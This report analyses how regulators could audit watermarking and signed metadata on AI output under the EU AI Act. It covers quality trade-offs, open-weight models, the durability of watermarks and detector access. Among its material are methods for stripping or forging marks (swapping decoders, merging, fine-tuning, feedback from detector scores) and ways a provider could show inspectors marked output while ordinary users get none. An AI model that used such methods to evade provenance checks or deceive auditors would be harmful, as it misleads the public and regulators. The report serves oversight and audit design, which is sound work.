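None of this evidence applies to images or audio. For those, an auditor should assess separately the two marks that signatories of the Code promise. Signed metadata is stored alongside the content and changes no pixel or audio sample, so quality loss can never justify omitting it.

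A watermark does alter the content. Engineers commonly express the size of the change in an image as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where a higher figure means a smaller change:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / average squared change in a colour value)

Colour values run from 0 to 255. If a watermark changes each value by 2, the PSNR is about 42 decibels, and if it changes each by 5, about 34. PSNR doesn't depend on where the changes fall. Grain that disappears in a photograph of a hedge can be visible in a clear sky, so a provider that reports only an average PSNR has not shown that people can't see the mark. Averages have the same weakness for audio, since a faint noise that music covers may be audible in a pause in speech.

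When a provider adds the watermark to a finished image or recording, it can save the file before and after, and viewers or listeners can compare the two blind. A watermark in the model's starting noise leaves no unmarked original, so the provider can only compare two large sets of pictures, marked and unmarked, made from the same prompts. Such watermarks survive regeneration best, so the more robust mark can be harder to test for quality.

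### How far quality and cost count in law

Article 50(2) does not mention output quality, so a provider that argues that marking lowers quality has to fit its case under one of the considerations the Article does name. The most natural choice is the limits of each type of content. For example, a two-line poem has little room for an unnoticeable watermark.

Even if marking lowers quality, on a close reading of the Article that affects only how strong the mark must be. A provider that left all its essays unmarked would have to argue that the loss of quality removes the duty to mark them.

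A provider that claims marking lowers quality would have to explain why its rivals can mark their output without that loss. The European Commission's definition of feasibility refers to "the specific technical architecture and operational environment concerned", so a provider with unusual software could argue that marking is not feasible for it. An ordinary chatbot company would have a much weaker case, because Google has watermarked Gemini's text for two years and found no loss of quality.

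Cost looks like an even weaker excuse. According to Anthropic, watermarking has a negligible effect on speed, and a watermarked model costs the same to run. The study for the Commission also rated the computing cost of marking text as low. App developers who buy text from another company's model may pay nothing extra for marking, because Claude's output comes already watermarked and OpenAI's customers can turn watermarking on. Building and running a detector costs money, but the Guidelines' narrow cost exceptions do not cover public chatbots.

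Some companies may point to lost customers, as Anthropic could after August. Such losses are hard to count as a cost of implementation. Users who leave because they dislike marked text have few alternatives in the EU, since the duty also applies to competitors.

Quality matters more in a dispute over how strong a watermark should be. SynthID-Text has a distorting setting that gives a stronger signal, and OpenAI has said that it could strengthen its watermark in languages where detection is poor. A regulator who sees a 42% detection rate in Romanian could reasonably ask why the company has not done so. The company could legitimately answer that a stronger watermark would make the Romanian text worse, if it can show by how much.

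### Testing the plea with matched outputs

An auditor can check a provider's claim about how marking affects quality by comparing outputs from the same model and prompts, with and without the watermark. OpenAI's API lets customers control the watermark, so an auditor can produce both sets without the provider's help. Claude has no such switch, so Anthropic would have to supply the unmarked outputs. Nemecek and colleagues note that this requires only a configuration flag.

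A sound test would run roughly as follows:

1. The provider states its claim precisely, for example that a stronger watermark makes Romanian summaries less accurate, and by how much.
2. The auditor chooses the prompts and fixes, in advance, the size of loss that would matter.
3. The provider generates three arms, as in the experiment above, and repeats the marked arm with several keys.
4. Raters who don't know which text is which compare them. Where answers are right or wrong, a program can do the scoring.
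5. The provider repeats the marked arm with gentler options, such as a lower strength or a watermark that skips predictable words, and measures detection each time.

The fifth step decides most cases. A provider can always find a watermark that ruins text, so its claim that marking lowers quality deserves weight only if the accepted alternatives also ruin text.

The auditor should also run the detector on the marked passages from the provider's quality test and on replies collected through ordinary accounts. If the detector finds the mark in 90% of the test passages but only 50% of comparable ordinary replies, the provider probably tested a stronger watermark than the one it uses.

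The number of answers needed depends on the loss the auditor wants to rule out. Suppose an unmarked model answers 60% of factual questions correctly and the watermark really makes no difference. To have a 90% chance that the 95% confidence interval falls wholly inside a margin of *d*, each arm needs about:

*n* ≈ 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96 + 1.64)² / *d*²

| Largest loss the auditor would accept | Answers needed in each arm |
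|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | about 2,500 |
| 2 percentage points | about 15,600 |
| 1 percentage point | about 62,000 |

The formula treats the answers as independent. Repeated answers to the same prompt are not, so it is better to use many prompts than to repeat a few. Halving the margin quadruples the number of answers needed. A regulator who wants to rule out a one-point loss will need a program to grade the answers, because 124,000 are too many for human raters.

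A small test that finds "no significant difference" supports neither side. With 200 answers in each arm, the confidence interval would extend almost ten percentage points either way, so the watermark could be harmless or could seriously lower quality. The provider is asking for leniency and, under the Guidelines, is responsible for showing that its marking complies, so an inconclusive result should count against its request.

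| What the matched outputs show | What follows for the provider |
|---|---|
| Marked text differs from unmarked text no more than a new seed does | The plea fails |
| Quality falls only in computer code | The provider may leave code unmarked, but still has to mark prose |
| Quality falls at the current strength, but a gentler accepted method avoids the loss and detects about as well | The provider should change its method |
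| Quality falls with every accepted method at the strength the regulator wants | The provider has a fair case for a weaker mark on that kind of text |
| Single answers are as good as before, but repeated answers are more alike | The provider should vary its seeds before it asks for any allowance |

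## Who is responsible when the model's weights are public?

OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on their own servers, so they decide whether the output carries a mark. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, because anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and run them on their own computer with any software.

Most marks come from the software that runs a model, not from its weights. An image service writes signed metadata after the model has finished the picture, and usually adds the watermark then too. SynthID-Text changes how the software draws each token from the model's probabilities. If someone runs the same weights in a program that lacks the marking step, the output has no mark, even though nobody has removed one. In 2022, the developers of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, published a script that added an invisible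 watermark to its pictures. Users could avoid the watermark by deleting the line that added it or by using another program.

Signed metadata has a further weakness on private computers. A program that signs files there must either contact a server or contain the private key, and a user who extracts the key can sign anything. Bontcheva and colleagues accept this weakness. The Code normally requires signatories to keep their keys secret, but makes an exception where that is impossible, as when the system runs locally. An auditor should therefore give less weight to a valid signature from a locally run program than to one from a company's server.

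### One model, three kinds of release

Article 50 applies to providers of AI systems, including free and open-source ones, but a model is only a component of a system. A developer's duties can therefore depend on what it releases with the weights.

Under the Guidelines, Article 50 does not require a developer who trains an image model and uploads only the weights to mark anything, whatever the licence. The European Commission encourages developers to build marking into their models because it helps the companies that later build products on them. An authority can't fine a developer for not doing so, but it has two other ways to raise the matter. If the developer has voluntarily signed the Code, the authority can ask for its compliance documents and for access to its marking and detection tools. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable models,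 the Commission says that marking may be one of the measures a developer takes to reduce that risk. The AI Office could reasonably ask such a developer why it left marking out.

The Code's first draft, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), would have required signatories that release open-weight models to encode a mark in the weights during training, and every signatory that supplies models to build in marking before release. Conventus Law (2026) pointed out in May that the second draft still made marking an obligation for model developers, while the Commission's draft Guidelines only encouraged it. The final Code also only encourages it, which leaves marking to the many companies that build on models rather than the few that make them.

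If the developer also offers a free program that generates pictures from prompts, that program is an AI system. The developer is therefore its provider and must have marking and detection working when it is released. The Commission ties this duty to the system "as placed on the market", so on the most natural reading, the developer is not in breach if a user later deletes the marking step.

An authority can install the program, generate pictures with the default settings and check them for marks. If the program is open source, officials can also read the code to see whether marking is on by default and how easily a user can turn it off. They usually can't read the code of a closed chatbot. The AI Office would handle this case because one company made both the model and the system.

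Someone who modifies the program and offers it under their own name becomes the provider of a new system and must mark its output. The original developer remains responsible only for the original. A private person who removes the marking step at home and doesn't share the program probably has no duty that an authority could enforce. An organisation that builds a system on open weights for its own staff would need one of the narrow exemptions, such as the one for internal technical documents, because the Commission says the duty also covers systems put into service for one's own use.

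Suppose a start-up runs a picture website on the developer's weights. The start-up is the provider, and it must mark its pictures even though the weights came without a mark. It controls the servers, so it can add metadata and a watermark to every picture. It may use the developer's marking tool and detector, but it remains responsible for both.

The national authority could ask the start-up:

- which model and version it uses, and whether it has changed the weights
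- where in its software the marking takes place
- for test results from its own service
- for access to the detector, or to the company that runs it.

If the start-up has signed the Code, it may rely partly on the developer's documents and test results to show compliance. For open-source marking tools, Bontcheva and colleagues ask the start-up to document only what public information doesn't already cover. The developer's test results may not apply if the start-up has retrained the model and relies on a watermark in the weights, because retraining can destroy most of the watermark's signal.

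### What a licence can add

Developers could try to use the licence to keep marks in place downstream. However, the Code acknowledges that Measure 1.2's ban on tampering with metadata marks cannot guarantee downstream compliance. Free and open-source licences let people modify what they receive, so a notice in the documentation is enough for models released under them.

Many open-weight models have licences that restrict their use, for instance by barring commercial products. Such a licence probably does not count as free and open-source, so a signatory would need the full prohibition. An auditor can check this by reading the licence and the model's download page. Whatever the licence, the measure covers only metadata. It doesn't require the developer to tell users to keep the watermark step, though the watermark matters more than metadata once a picture is online.

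California went further in its 2024 Act. A provider that licensed its system to another company had to require the licensee by contract to keep the system able to embed the hidden disclosure. If the provider learned that a licensee had disabled this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee had to stop using the system. These terms suit a company with a few dozen business customers better than a model that strangers download under a standard open-source licence, because some of those licences, such as Apache 2.0, are irrevocable. SB 1000 has since rewritten the duties on licensees.

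### Putting a watermark into the weights

If the weights themselves produce a watermark, any ordinary program that runs the model gives the user marked output. Researchers have tried this for images and text.

Fernandez and colleagues introduced the best-known method for images, Stable Signature, in 2023. Models such as Stable Diffusion first generate a compressed version of a picture, which a separate decoder then turns into pixels. Fernandez and colleagues trained the decoder a little further until every picture it produced contained a fixed string of bits. Their detector still identified more than 90% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their area, with fewer than one false alarm in a million.

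A user who has an unmarked decoder for the same model can avoid the watermark by using it in place of the marked one. In 2024 Hu and colleagues showed that training the marked decoder further could also remove the watermark while keeping the pictures' visual quality.

*OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes a newer approach for models that compose a picture from a fixed set of image tokens, much as a chatbot composes text. The watermark makes the model more likely to choose some image tokens than others. On one older generator, the detector found 90% of marked pictures at a 1% false-positive rate, and a standard measure of image quality worsened by 4.6%. This is a single demonstration, and the paper's durability tests cover text models.

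For text, the most common method is distillation. A developer adds an ordinary watermark to a model's output and trains a copy of the model to imitate that output. The copy learns to favour the same tokens, so it produces the watermark without any extra code. However, it learns the pattern imperfectly, while the detector still looks for the original. OpenMark, a method from Xue and colleagues, therefore trains the watermark pattern together with the model, so that the pattern becomes one the model can learn. It also prepares the model for the kind of retraining that would erase the watermark fastest.

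A developer can also edit the weights directly. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change only the model's last layer, a large table of numbers that converts the model's internal state into a score for every token. They add a second table, built from three parts:

Added table = *G* × *S* × *P*

*P* rearranges the internal state so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. *S* uses the result to choose among a limited number of green lists, and *G* raises the scores of the tokens on the chosen list. Because the choice depends on meaning, a reworded sentence tends to get the same list. After a chat model paraphrased the marked texts, the detector still found 91% of those from one model and 79% of those from another. Other researchers have found far lower rates for ordinary text watermarks, but the tests used different paraphrasers, so the figures are not directly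 comparable.

The detector compares two versions of the model. For a text of *T* tokens, it calculates:

Score = (1/*T*) × sum of log(probability under the marked model / probability under the original model)

If the marked model gives each token a probability 10% higher than the original does, the score is log 1.1, or about 0.095. Text from elsewhere should usually score lower, by an amount that depends on its source. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that their score is therefore not a formal statistical test and has no built-in false-positive rate. An auditor would have to measure that rate on several kinds of unmarked text.

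OpenStamp's detector needs the original weights, which the developer must keep secret. Anyone with both the original and marked weights could subtract one from the other to recover the added table, or run the original, unmarked model. OpenStamp is therefore no use for a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

Watermarking reduced quality only slightly in most tests. OpenStamp made no statistically detectable difference on three standard benchmarks. OpenMark raised the perplexity of text from Meta's Llama-3-8B from 3.6 to 4.2, while ordinary distillation raised it to 4.9, and lowered accuracy on four benchmarks by at most 0.43 percentage points. The drop was larger for an AI agent, whose accuracy on its tasks fell by 8.4%. *MarkTune* (2025) reports that training a model to strengthen an existing weight-based watermark, while penalising any loss of quality, brings the result close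 to that of watermarks applied during generation.

### How long the mark lasts

People routinely change open models after downloading them. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) sorts the changes into four kinds:

- Quantisation stores the weights with less precision, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.
- Pruning sets some of the weights to zero.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models.
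- Fine-tuning trains the model further on new material.

Xue and colleagues applied all four to watermarked versions of Llama-3-8B. The table gives the share of marked 200-token texts that the detector found at a target false-positive rate of 1%, for OpenMark and for the best of three earlier methods in each test.

| Change to the model | OpenMark | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% |
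| Quantisation to 4 bits (two methods) | 79% to 91% | 81% to 83% |
| Pruning half the weights (two methods) | 84% to 89% | 78% to 80% |
| Merging with the unmarked original, at a ratio of 0.1 | 78% | 59% |
| Merging with the unmarked original, half and half | 28% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 300 steps | 43% | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 1,500 steps | 17% | 8% |

Compressing a model does little harm to its watermark, but merging or fine-tuning the model removes most of the signal. People who do this might not know that the model had a watermark. A company that fine-tunes a model to make it better at mathematics would weaken the mark as a side effect.

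Merging is cheap because it needs no training. The simplest form takes a weighted average of each pair of weights:

Merged weight = *α* × marked weight + (1 − *α*) × other weight

If a watermarked model's weights are averaged equally with those of its unmarked original, the merged model keeps only half of every change that the watermark made. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. They tried to make the watermark survive by simulating merges during training. At every step, their program temporarily averages the marked model with its unmarked original in random proportions, then adjusts the marked model so that the average still produces watermarked text.

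With one common merging method, this training method raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Before merging, the model's watermark and text quality were about the same as with ordinary distillation. Training took about six hours on eight graphics processors, compared with four hours on four for ordinary distillation. That is three times the computing, but still a small expense for a company that trains its own models. However, fine-tuning remained a serious problem. Fine-tuning the model on German or mathematics cut detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on text of the kind used for fine-tuning, and to between 28% and 40% on other text.

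Testing only one kind of text can also hide damage to the watermark. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned an OpenStamp model to follow instructions. The detector still found every marked text when the model continued news articles, but only 70% when it answered users' requests. With distillation, the figures were 95% and 9%. A developer that tested only news articles could honestly report that its watermark was durable, even if it had mostly disappeared from the chatbot replies people would read.

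These losses mean that audits need larger samples. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a watermarked model, adds no mark of its own, and the detector then finds only 17% of marked passages at a 1% false-positive rate. An auditor would need about 8,500 passages to estimate the marking rate to within five percentage points, compared with about 400 for a detector that finds 80%. It is simpler to require the start-up to add a watermark on its own servers, where fine-tuning can't weaken it.

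### How many open models come with marking switched on

The few available figures suggest that most open models do not mark their output. In a survey of image generators, Rijsbosch and colleagues found marks in the images from only two of the ten models and demonstrations from Hugging Face. The survey did not cover video or text.

Research papers give indirect evidence that developers release open-weight text models without watermarks. Bakshi and colleagues added their watermark to models from six widely used families (Llama, Mistral, Phi, Olmo, Qwen and SmolLM) and treated the original releases as unmarked. They also published watermarked versions of four popular models, but most people will presumably download the developers' versions.

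Whether an open model's output is watermarked also depends on the software used to run it and how that software is set up. Hugging Face's Diffusers library, which many people use to run image models, watermarks pictures from one Stable Diffusion model by default, but only if the user has installed a separate watermarking package. The company's library for language models includes SynthID-Text, which stays off unless a programmer turns it on. An auditor who reports that an open model "has a watermark" should therefore name the software, its version and its settings.

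### Can anyone enforce the duty?

The main objection is that the people most likely to deceive others can easily avoid the mark. A fraudster can download an open model, run it without a marking step, and never deal with a provider that an authority could fine. A new rule cannot recall unmarked weights that are already on thousands of computers. Merged models make this worse, because the person who uploads one has released only a model and so has no duty under Article 50, even if merging weakened an existing mark. Some uploaders are anonymous or outside the EU.

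All of this is true of private use, but not of the start-up with a picture website. Its service is public, so an official can open an account and test it. The start-up can be identified, and it can mark its images whether or not the model does. Article 50 is therefore as enforceable for such services as it is for a company with a closed model, provided that the country has a working authority.

Default settings can also affect people whom no authority will ever contact. Six providers in the survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues had apparently marked their output without deciding to, probably because their open-source model came with a watermark. The effect of defaults depends on how many people change them, which is hard to measure. The many endorsements of the tool that promised to remove Claude's watermark suggest that some users want to avoid marks, but do not show that anyone used it.

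Suppose 80% of an open model's pictures come from public services that mark everything, and 20% from private computers. If marking is on by default and a tenth of private pictures come from users who turn it off, 98% of all pictures carry a mark. If it is off by default and a tenth come from users who turn it on, the share is 82%. The developer's choice of default would therefore greatly affect how many pictures are marked, but it would do little to prevent fraud, since most people with something to hide would turn marking off.

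Regulators could also press hosting sites to help, since a few of them distribute most open models. The sites could require each download page to state whether a model marks its output, or list marked versions first. The AI Act's marking rule requires neither. Under the EU's general law on product checks, an authority can order a website to remove a listing only when nothing else would eliminate a serious risk, and a missing watermark is unlikely to count as one. California's 2025 amendment is stricter. From January 2027, it bars hosting sites from knowingly offering a generative system that does not embed the disclosures the state requires. The word "knowingly" may limit its effect, because a site that never tests the systems it hosts can claim it didn't know.

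## What can be checked only with the provider's cooperation?

An official with an ordinary account can collect a chatbot's replies and count how many the detector flags, but can't see whether a low count comes from a weak watermark, a strict threshold or a setting that turns marking off for some texts. Nemecek and colleagues took twelve statements that companies and users had made about text watermarks and sorted them by who could settle them.

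| Who can settle it | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | The watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens | Reading the text character by character and checking the token count |
| Outsiders, if the provider helps | The watermark doesn't lower the quality of Claude's answers | Matched outputs from the deployed model |
| An independent auditor | Nobody can trace the watermark to a customer | Access to the way the company creates and assigns its keys |

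In 2025, outsiders found invisible Unicode characters in ChatGPT's output. OpenAI said they were a by-product of training.

A provider can move a claim from one row to another. OpenAI moved the claim about quality to the first row for some of its models by letting API customers turn the watermark on or off.

The claim that a watermark can't trace text to a user is the hardest to check. The published SynthID-Text method puts no information about the user into the text. But a provider could give each customer a separate key and find out who generated a text by trying the keys until one fits. The text would look the same to readers, and a public detector that tried every key would give the same answers as one that used a single shared key. Anthropic says that nothing in its watermark or key identifies a user, and nobody outside the company can confirm or refute that.

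An auditor on the provider's premises could bring long replies from 20 unrelated accounts and have the provider score them all with one key. High scores for all the replies would show that the accounts share that key. The provider could still apply a customer key on top of the shared one, so the auditor would also have to read the code that selects keys.

Calibration records can also be evidence that a provider uses separate keys for different customers. If a provider tried 10,000 customer keys on every text, it would have to cut the false-positive rate for each key to one in a million to keep the overall rate at 1%. By the usual normal approximation, a text would then have to be about four times as long as with a single key to have an even chance of detection. An unusually strict threshold is a reason to ask how many keys the provider uses.

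### A method and a product that uses it

In public arguments about watermarks, people often treat results for a published method as results for a company's product. Some critics of Claude's watermark relied on findings about green-list watermarks, which Anthropic doesn't use. Anthropic made a similar inference when it supported its claim about Claude's quality partly with Google's test on Gemini.

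Two products can use the same method and still differ in the strength of the watermark, the threshold of the detector and the texts that carry no mark. Published results for a method therefore may not hold for a particular product, a limit that Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge in their experiment on two open-weight models. A regulator can use published research to decide what to ask a provider, but only tests of the provider's own system can show how well that system works.

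### What an inspector would ask for

Measure 4.1 of the Code (Bontcheva et al.) requires signatories to keep a file on how they carry out the Code's measures. The description need only be "high-level", so a company could satisfy the measure with a few pages and no figures. Under Measure 4.4, an authority can make a reasoned request for that file and for access to the marking and detection solutions. The measure doesn't mention settings, keys or test data, so an inspector should name each item in the request and, if the company refuses, use the authority's general power to demand information.

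| Item | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance file | Which marks the company says it applies, and whose tools it uses | Whether the software does what the file describes |
| Watermark settings, including any cut-off | Whether the product uses the method and strength that the company tested | How much of the output falls below the cut-off, unless the company counts it |
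| Key records | How many keys exist, who can use them and when they changed | Whether there are keys outside the records |
| Calibration data | Whether the company set its threshold on texts like those in the audit | How the detector performs on new kinds of text |
| Raw detector scores | Whether unflagged texts carry a weak mark or none | Why the mark is weak or missing |
| Matched outputs | The product's true-positive rate and the effect on quality | Whether ordinary users get the same watermark |
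| Records of known failures | What the company knew, when, and what it did | Faults that nobody noticed |

A cut-off is a level of entropy below which the software stops marking. Anthropic says it leaves exact terms unmarked, which could mean that it uses a cut-off, or only that the key has no effect when the model has just one plausible choice. According to Nemecek and colleagues, no company discloses whether it uses a cut-off, what level it sets, or how much output falls below that level.

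Suppose a cut-off leaves 70% of the tokens in a travel essay marked but only 25% of those in a legal summary, and the marked tokens carry equally strong signals. The signal per token is then 2.8 times weaker in the summary, so the summary has to be about eight times as long as the essay to have the same chance of detection, even though the company could truthfully say that it watermarks both.

Raw detector scores let an auditor distinguish faults that look identical in yes-or-no results. Suppose a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flags 6 of 100 replies, each 200 tokens long. The provider may be marking every reply weakly, or marking a few strongly and leaving the rest unmarked. Feasibility can excuse only the first fault. With 30 tournament rounds, the raw scores of the other 94 replies would average about 0.504 in the first case and 0.500 in the second. That gap is more than six times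 the typical chance variation in the average.

Measure 4.2 requires signatories to follow up on shortcomings that they find or that others report with evidence. Some of these are public. For example, Anthropic lists six older models whose text may not reliably carry the watermark at certain settings. An inspector would ask what share of those models' traffic uses these settings, which only Anthropic knows.

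Little of this would be expensive to supply. Nemecek and colleagues point out that existing detectors already calculate a score before they reduce it to a verdict. They propose five requirements:

1. Each provider releases matched outputs and a detector that reports its score, together with the thresholds that turn scores into verdicts.
2. Each provider discloses its watermark settings, including any cut-off and the share of each type of content that falls below it.
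3. Accredited auditors examine how providers manage their keys, and providers publish their detectors' error rates and let people dispute a result without depending on the company alone.
4. Evaluators agree on one test protocol, with separate results for each language and type of content.
5. Providers offer a common way to submit a text and receive a scored answer, and specify how a file's watermark and metadata stay consistent after editing.

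A provider can meet the first two on its own, but the others need an auditor, a protocol and a forum that no single company can create. Nemecek and colleagues argue that publishing the settings would not make marks easier to remove, because the attacks that work, such as rewriting, don't depend on the settings.

The Code partly meets the fifth requirement by making signatories connect their detectors, but it doesn't require a score. It does little to help someone dispute a result. A signed result proves what the detector's output was but doesn't prove that the output was correct.

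### How a provider could pass a test and still fail the duty

In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, and the EU later added road tests to its approval procedure. An authority auditing AI output marking can similarly compare what a provider shows inspectors with what ordinary customers receive.

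Even a provider that isn't cheating may give inspectors a well-maintained test account while an old phone app or an export function produces unmarked files. An authority can detect this by sending the same prompts on the same day through the test account and through accounts it has opened itself. It can also ask the provider for a daily count, taken from its servers, of responses generated with marking turned off on each route, such as the app or the export function.

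A provider might mark text only when a request comes from an EU internet address. An inspector in Brussels would then find every reply marked, but a German firm whose software runs on a server in Virginia would receive unmarked text for German readers. The inspector should therefore ask the provider how its system decides who is in the EU, then test an account with an EU billing address through a server outside the EU.

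The detector's results can also mislead an inspector. If it returned a positive result for every text submitted from an authority's account, the provider would appear to mark all its output. The inspector could detect this by including unmarked control texts. A smaller change, such as a lower threshold for official accounts, would show up if a university or newsroom with its own access submitted the same batch and compared its results with the authority's.

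A detector could also identify the provider's output by searching a database of stored replies, without reading any watermark. It would do very well on fresh, unaltered samples, but relying on it would fall short of the Code, which doesn't accept logging alone. An inspector can find out which technique the detector uses by submitting altered texts.

| What the inspector submits | Watermark detector | Search of stored replies | Classifier that judges style |
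|---|---|---|---|
| A long reply, unchanged | Usually flags it | Flags it | Usually flags it |
| Forty fragments of 20 tokens, each from a different reply, joined together | Often flags it | Misses it, unless it searches for fragments | Unpredictable |
| A reply that another model has paraphrased | Usually misses it | May flag it, if it compares meaning | Usually flags it |
| Unmarked text from another company's model | Rarely flags it | Doesn't flag it | Usually flags it |
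| A reply generated with logging switched off | Usually flags it | Misses it | Usually flags it |

The joined fragments work because a watermark with a four-token window loses only the first four tokens of each piece. An 800-token text therefore keeps 80% of the signal, which makes it about as detectable as 510 unbroken tokens. The last row is possible because signatories that log output must let users control what the system stores.

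If a detector still finds nearly all marked texts after scattered changes to a tenth of their tokens, far more than the edit-survival rule predicts, it is probably using a database as well as the mark. With the provider's cooperation, an inspector can confirm or rule this out by having the detector run on a computer with no connection to the company's stored data.

### Why keys and scores are sensitive

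Most text watermarks use the same key to create and detect the mark, so anyone who obtained the key could forge marks as well as find them. Changing the key after a leak would only partly fix the problem. The provider would still have to accept the stolen key for texts made before the change, and a forger could easily give a new text an earlier date.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, to request only the data they strictly need, and to delete it when they no longer need it. Measure 4.4 of the Code refers to this protection. These duties don't prevent theft, and an authority that held the keys of a hundred providers would be an attractive target. For most purposes, the provider can run the detector on the inspector's texts while the inspector watches, so the inspector doesn't need a copy of the key.

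Access to the detector is sensitive because an attacker can use its answers as feedback. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much this feedback helps attackers who rewrite texts to remove or forge the mark. They tested four text watermarks, with detectors set to a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| What the attacker can see | Removal succeeded | Forgery succeeded |
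|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% to 95% | 0% to 0.4% |
| A yes-or-no answer | 81% to 99% | 0.3% to 1.1% |
| A score for every token | 99.5% to 100% | 6% to 79% |

Access to a yes-or-no detector added fairly little risk, because rewriting a text usually destroys the watermark anyway. Access to detector scores made forgery practical, and Milis and colleagues found that one score for the whole text helped an attacker about as much as a score for every token. This weakens the case for keeping yes-or-no text detectors private. It also suggests that the scores Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release should go only to accredited auditors.

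*Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) raises the privacy concern that compliance staff authorised to check a company's published reports for AI text could also use an unrestricted detector to scan employees' internal drafts.

### Can a public check replace trust in the provider?

*DHMark* (2026) distinguishes public detection, in which anyone can run the detector, from public verifiability, in which the provider also controls who can create a valid mark. A regulator would want public verifiability, since a mark that anyone can forge is weak evidence of where the content came from.

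Milis and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, propose a compromise with two keys. The software picks one of the keys at random for each token. The provider publishes one and keeps the other secret, so anyone can check the public half of the watermark. The provider can also compare the halves:

Imbalance = score under the public key − score under the private key

The public and private scores are about equal in an untouched text. An attacker who uses the public detector can change only the public score, which creates an imbalance. The strongest forgeries fooled the public detector on almost every text, but the private comparison caught most of them. The drawback is weaker public detection, since by a rough calculation the public half needs about twice as much text as both halves together. The provider would also still make the final judgment on whether someone had tampered with a text.

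Cryptography could, in principle, let outsiders detect a watermark without the provider's cooperation. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) hid a digital signature in a model's choice of words, so that anyone with the public key could verify it but only the holder of the private key could create it. Milis and colleagues object that detection works only if an unbroken stretch of text survives. If the stretch were 300 tokens long, replacing one token in a hundred at random would leave it intact only about 5% of the time. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) shows that a more robust version is possible for images if researchers can build a descriptor that stays nearly the same after ordinary edits and that nobody can reproduce with a different picture. For text, Milis and colleagues know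 of no cryptographic scheme that is robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

Another approach keeps the key secret but proves that the provider ran the detector honestly. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) applies it to SynthID-Text and two other watermarks. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from its key that would no longer match if the provider switched keys. For each text, the provider's software then produces the detector's score and a proof that it calculated the score with the committed key. Anyone can check the proof in less than two seconds.

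Producing the proofs takes much longer. Duan and colleagues needed about 32 seconds for a SynthID-Text passage of 200 tokens and 175 seconds for one of 2,000. An audit of 1,000 200-token passages would take roughly nine hours on their machine, which an authority could easily accept. A bigger obstacle is that the provider would have to replace the function that generates the watermark's random numbers, so the method can't prove anything about text that Claude or Gemini has already produced. The proof also doesn't show that the chatbot uses the committed key for all its output, so an inspector would still have to collect replies from ordinary accounts and check whether they score above chance.

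*PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) attaches to each image a proof that the provider created the watermark correctly. In a test on 100 images with signed metadata but no watermark, a signature check alone accepted all of them, while PP-Mark accepted none. An ordinary watermark detector also rejected them all, so an inspector with a working detector doesn't need the proof to catch that fault. The proof helped against a subtler fraud, in which someone with the signing key invents watermark details that fit an unmarked image. A signature check combined with a detector accepted all of those images.

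The proof is slow to produce, however. Ko and Kim estimate 17 seconds for each one, so a service that made a million pictures a day would need about 200 machines running continuously. The 2.8-megabyte proof has to accompany the picture, and it covers only the exact original. After any change to the pixels, a checker has to rely on the watermark's score again. Ko and Kim have so far tested the method on only two image models, both versions of Stable Diffusion.

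## Which standards and tests could an audit rest on?

An auditor needs an accepted test to judge whether a provider's detector is good enough, even with proof that the provider ran it honestly. Nobody has agreed on such a test for watermarks, so for now Measure 4.2 of the Code lets providers design their own.

### Tests that providers design themselves

Signatories have to test their marking and detection under realistic conditions before they release a system and regularly afterwards. Bontcheva and colleagues expect recognised test methods to emerge later, in particular ones that the AI Office endorses after consulting the AI Board and a task force set up under the Code. Until then, signatories report their results on internal benchmarks and follow industry best practice. They can also choose to have independent experts attack their marks, or to test in a regulatory sandbox, where an authority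 supervises work on a system.

Results are hard to compare when companies design their own tests. Suppose two companies use the same watermark, which raises the average score per token from 0.50 to 0.57, and both set their detectors for 1% false positives. One company tests essays of 1,000 tokens and the other tests answers of 250. By a normal approximation, the first would report a true-positive rate of about 98% and the second about 46%. The gap would come only from the length of the test texts, so an auditor could not use these figures to rank the companies.

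The lack of a benchmark also affects companies that want to depart from the Code's combination of signed metadata and a watermark. A signatory may use another technique, perhaps only one, if it can prove to the authority that the technique does at least as well on all four legal qualities. For now, it may rely on documented internal tests, which the authority can review. But the Code gives no performance figures for the standard combination, so neither the signatory nor the authority knows what the alternative has to match.

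### Why no outside body has to assess marking

Before a company sells a regulated product in the EU, it often has to show that the product meets the legal requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. Many products can be assessed by the manufacturer alone, but for riskier ones, such as many medical devices, an independent organisation approved by a member state must examine the product or how it is made.

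Harmonised standards make the procedure easier, because a product that follows one is usually presumed to comply. The Commission asks the European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write these standards, and laboratories then test products against them. An accredited laboratory is one that a national body has checked and found competent to carry out particular tests.

The AI Act applies this system to high-risk AI. The marking duty is in a different part of the Act, and the European Commission describes the transparency rules as complementing those for high-risk systems. A company can therefore release a chatbot without a certificate or laboratory report on its marks. Any check by the authority happens after release. Even for most high-risk systems, the Act lets the provider do the assessment itself.

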